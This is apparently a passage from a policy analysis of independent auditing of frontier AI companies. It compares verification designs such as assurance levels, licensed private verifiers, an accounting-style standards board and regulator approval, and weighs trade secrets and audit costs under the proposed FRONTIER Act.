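If a company hires an auditor by the White House Accord's December deadline, the auditor may start work a month before the company's minimum internal standards are due. Until then, the auditor could compare the company's conduct with its published safety framework. For a company that signed the EU's Code of Practice, the auditor could also use the documents the code requires. The accord itself provides a short checklist, which includes whether the company has a separate internal team to test its controls.

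Assessors have begun to agree on standards for their own work. Transluce will report its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. These reports will help readers judge how independent an assessment was, but AEF-1 does not define what makes a model safe.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI has published its own guidance for assessors, with four areas and seven principles. It includes time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible when a finding could help an attacker. But if OpenAI chooses the areas, assessors may have trouble examining a danger the company has overlooked.

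An auditor could therefore say in January whether a company keeps its promises, but could offer only an opinion on whether those promises are adequate, because there would be no agreed standard. The timing also creates an odd incentive, since a company that heard its auditor's first criticisms in January could still write its minimum standards to require the missing safeguards or to leave them out.

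### Rival designs for outside verification

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to describe how thorough an audit is, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could use the levels to judge how much confidence an audit deserves. A six-week pilot and a year of unrestricted access could both produce a clean report, but the second would be much better evidence. The levels do not specify who may audit or who can act on the result, so they could be combined with any of the other designs.

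Freedman and Hadfield want a market of licensed verifiers, a version of what Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2020. The government would set the required outcome, and competing private firms would develop ways to test for it. Freedman's organisation, Fathom, promotes this design and praised the FRONTIER Act for adopting it. Fathom mainly argues that a law naming particular tests would soon be out of date, whereas competing verifiers could keep improving theirs. That is a good reason to leave methods flexible. But developers choose and presumably pay the verifiers, so verifiers might compete by being lenient. A regulator could reduce this risk by assigning verifiers to developers or, as the FRONTIER Act would allow, by having a second verifier repeat some of the work.

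The legal scholar Stavros Gadinis favours a standards board for AI like the one in accounting. In the United States, a private board writes the accounting rules that public companies must follow, and separate firms audit the accounts, so an auditor cannot win a client by offering easier rules. A similar board for AI could draw on the companies' expertise without letting each company write its own standard. However, accountants had generations of practice to turn into rules, while AI evaluators still disagree about what to measure. Common rules also failed to protect Enron's investors. The company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from Enron, and Congress then created a board to inspect auditors.

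Accounting also depends on companies recording each transaction when it happens. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without such records and truly independent verification. The gaps in OpenAI's transcripts support the point about records.

Of these designs, only approval by a regulator would keep a model from the public until someone outside the company had agreed to its release. It would come closest to the FAA's role but would be hard to combine with fast releases. If a review took 30 days and a developer finished a model every 12 to 16 days, the regulator would usually have two or three of that developer's models under review at once. It could reserve full reviews for models with substantially new abilities, but it would have to decide which changes were substantial.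 The FAA faced a similar decision when Boeing presented the 737 MAX as a version of an old aircraft.

All four designs need tests that work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) expects outside assessment to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise, but warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are very hard to build. An independent auditor with a poor test may still reach the wrong conclusion. Regular approval matters more when a failure would spread before anyone could withdraw the model, while embedded assessors may be better placed to find dangers during development. A sensible system might use both, though it would need more experts than either alone.

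### Secrets and cost

Developers object that auditors could expose their secrets. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. An auditor who worked for several developers could also carry ideas between them, even unintentionally, and METR now has staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

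The FRONTIER Act would let developers require the annual auditors to work on the developers' premises and limit what the auditors copy. It would also exempt IVO reports from freedom-of-information requests. OpenAI's programme includes cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. The companies' willingness to admit assessors suggests that they consider the risk manageable.

An annual audit would burden smaller companies more. If it cost $5 million, it would add 0.15% to the AI spending of a developer that only just qualified as very large, which would spend about $3.3 billion a year. It would add 1.5% for a developer at the bottom of the large tier, which would spend about $330 million a year. That developer might have only $17 million in annual revenue, and the audit would take almost a third of it. The bill spares such companies continuous assessment by an IVO, which would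 probably cost more than the audit. A smaller developer's framework would still have to explain how it uses a third party to assess its safeguards. But the bill would not require that party to hold a licence or report directly to the government, even if the developer's model was as dangerous as a larger rival's.
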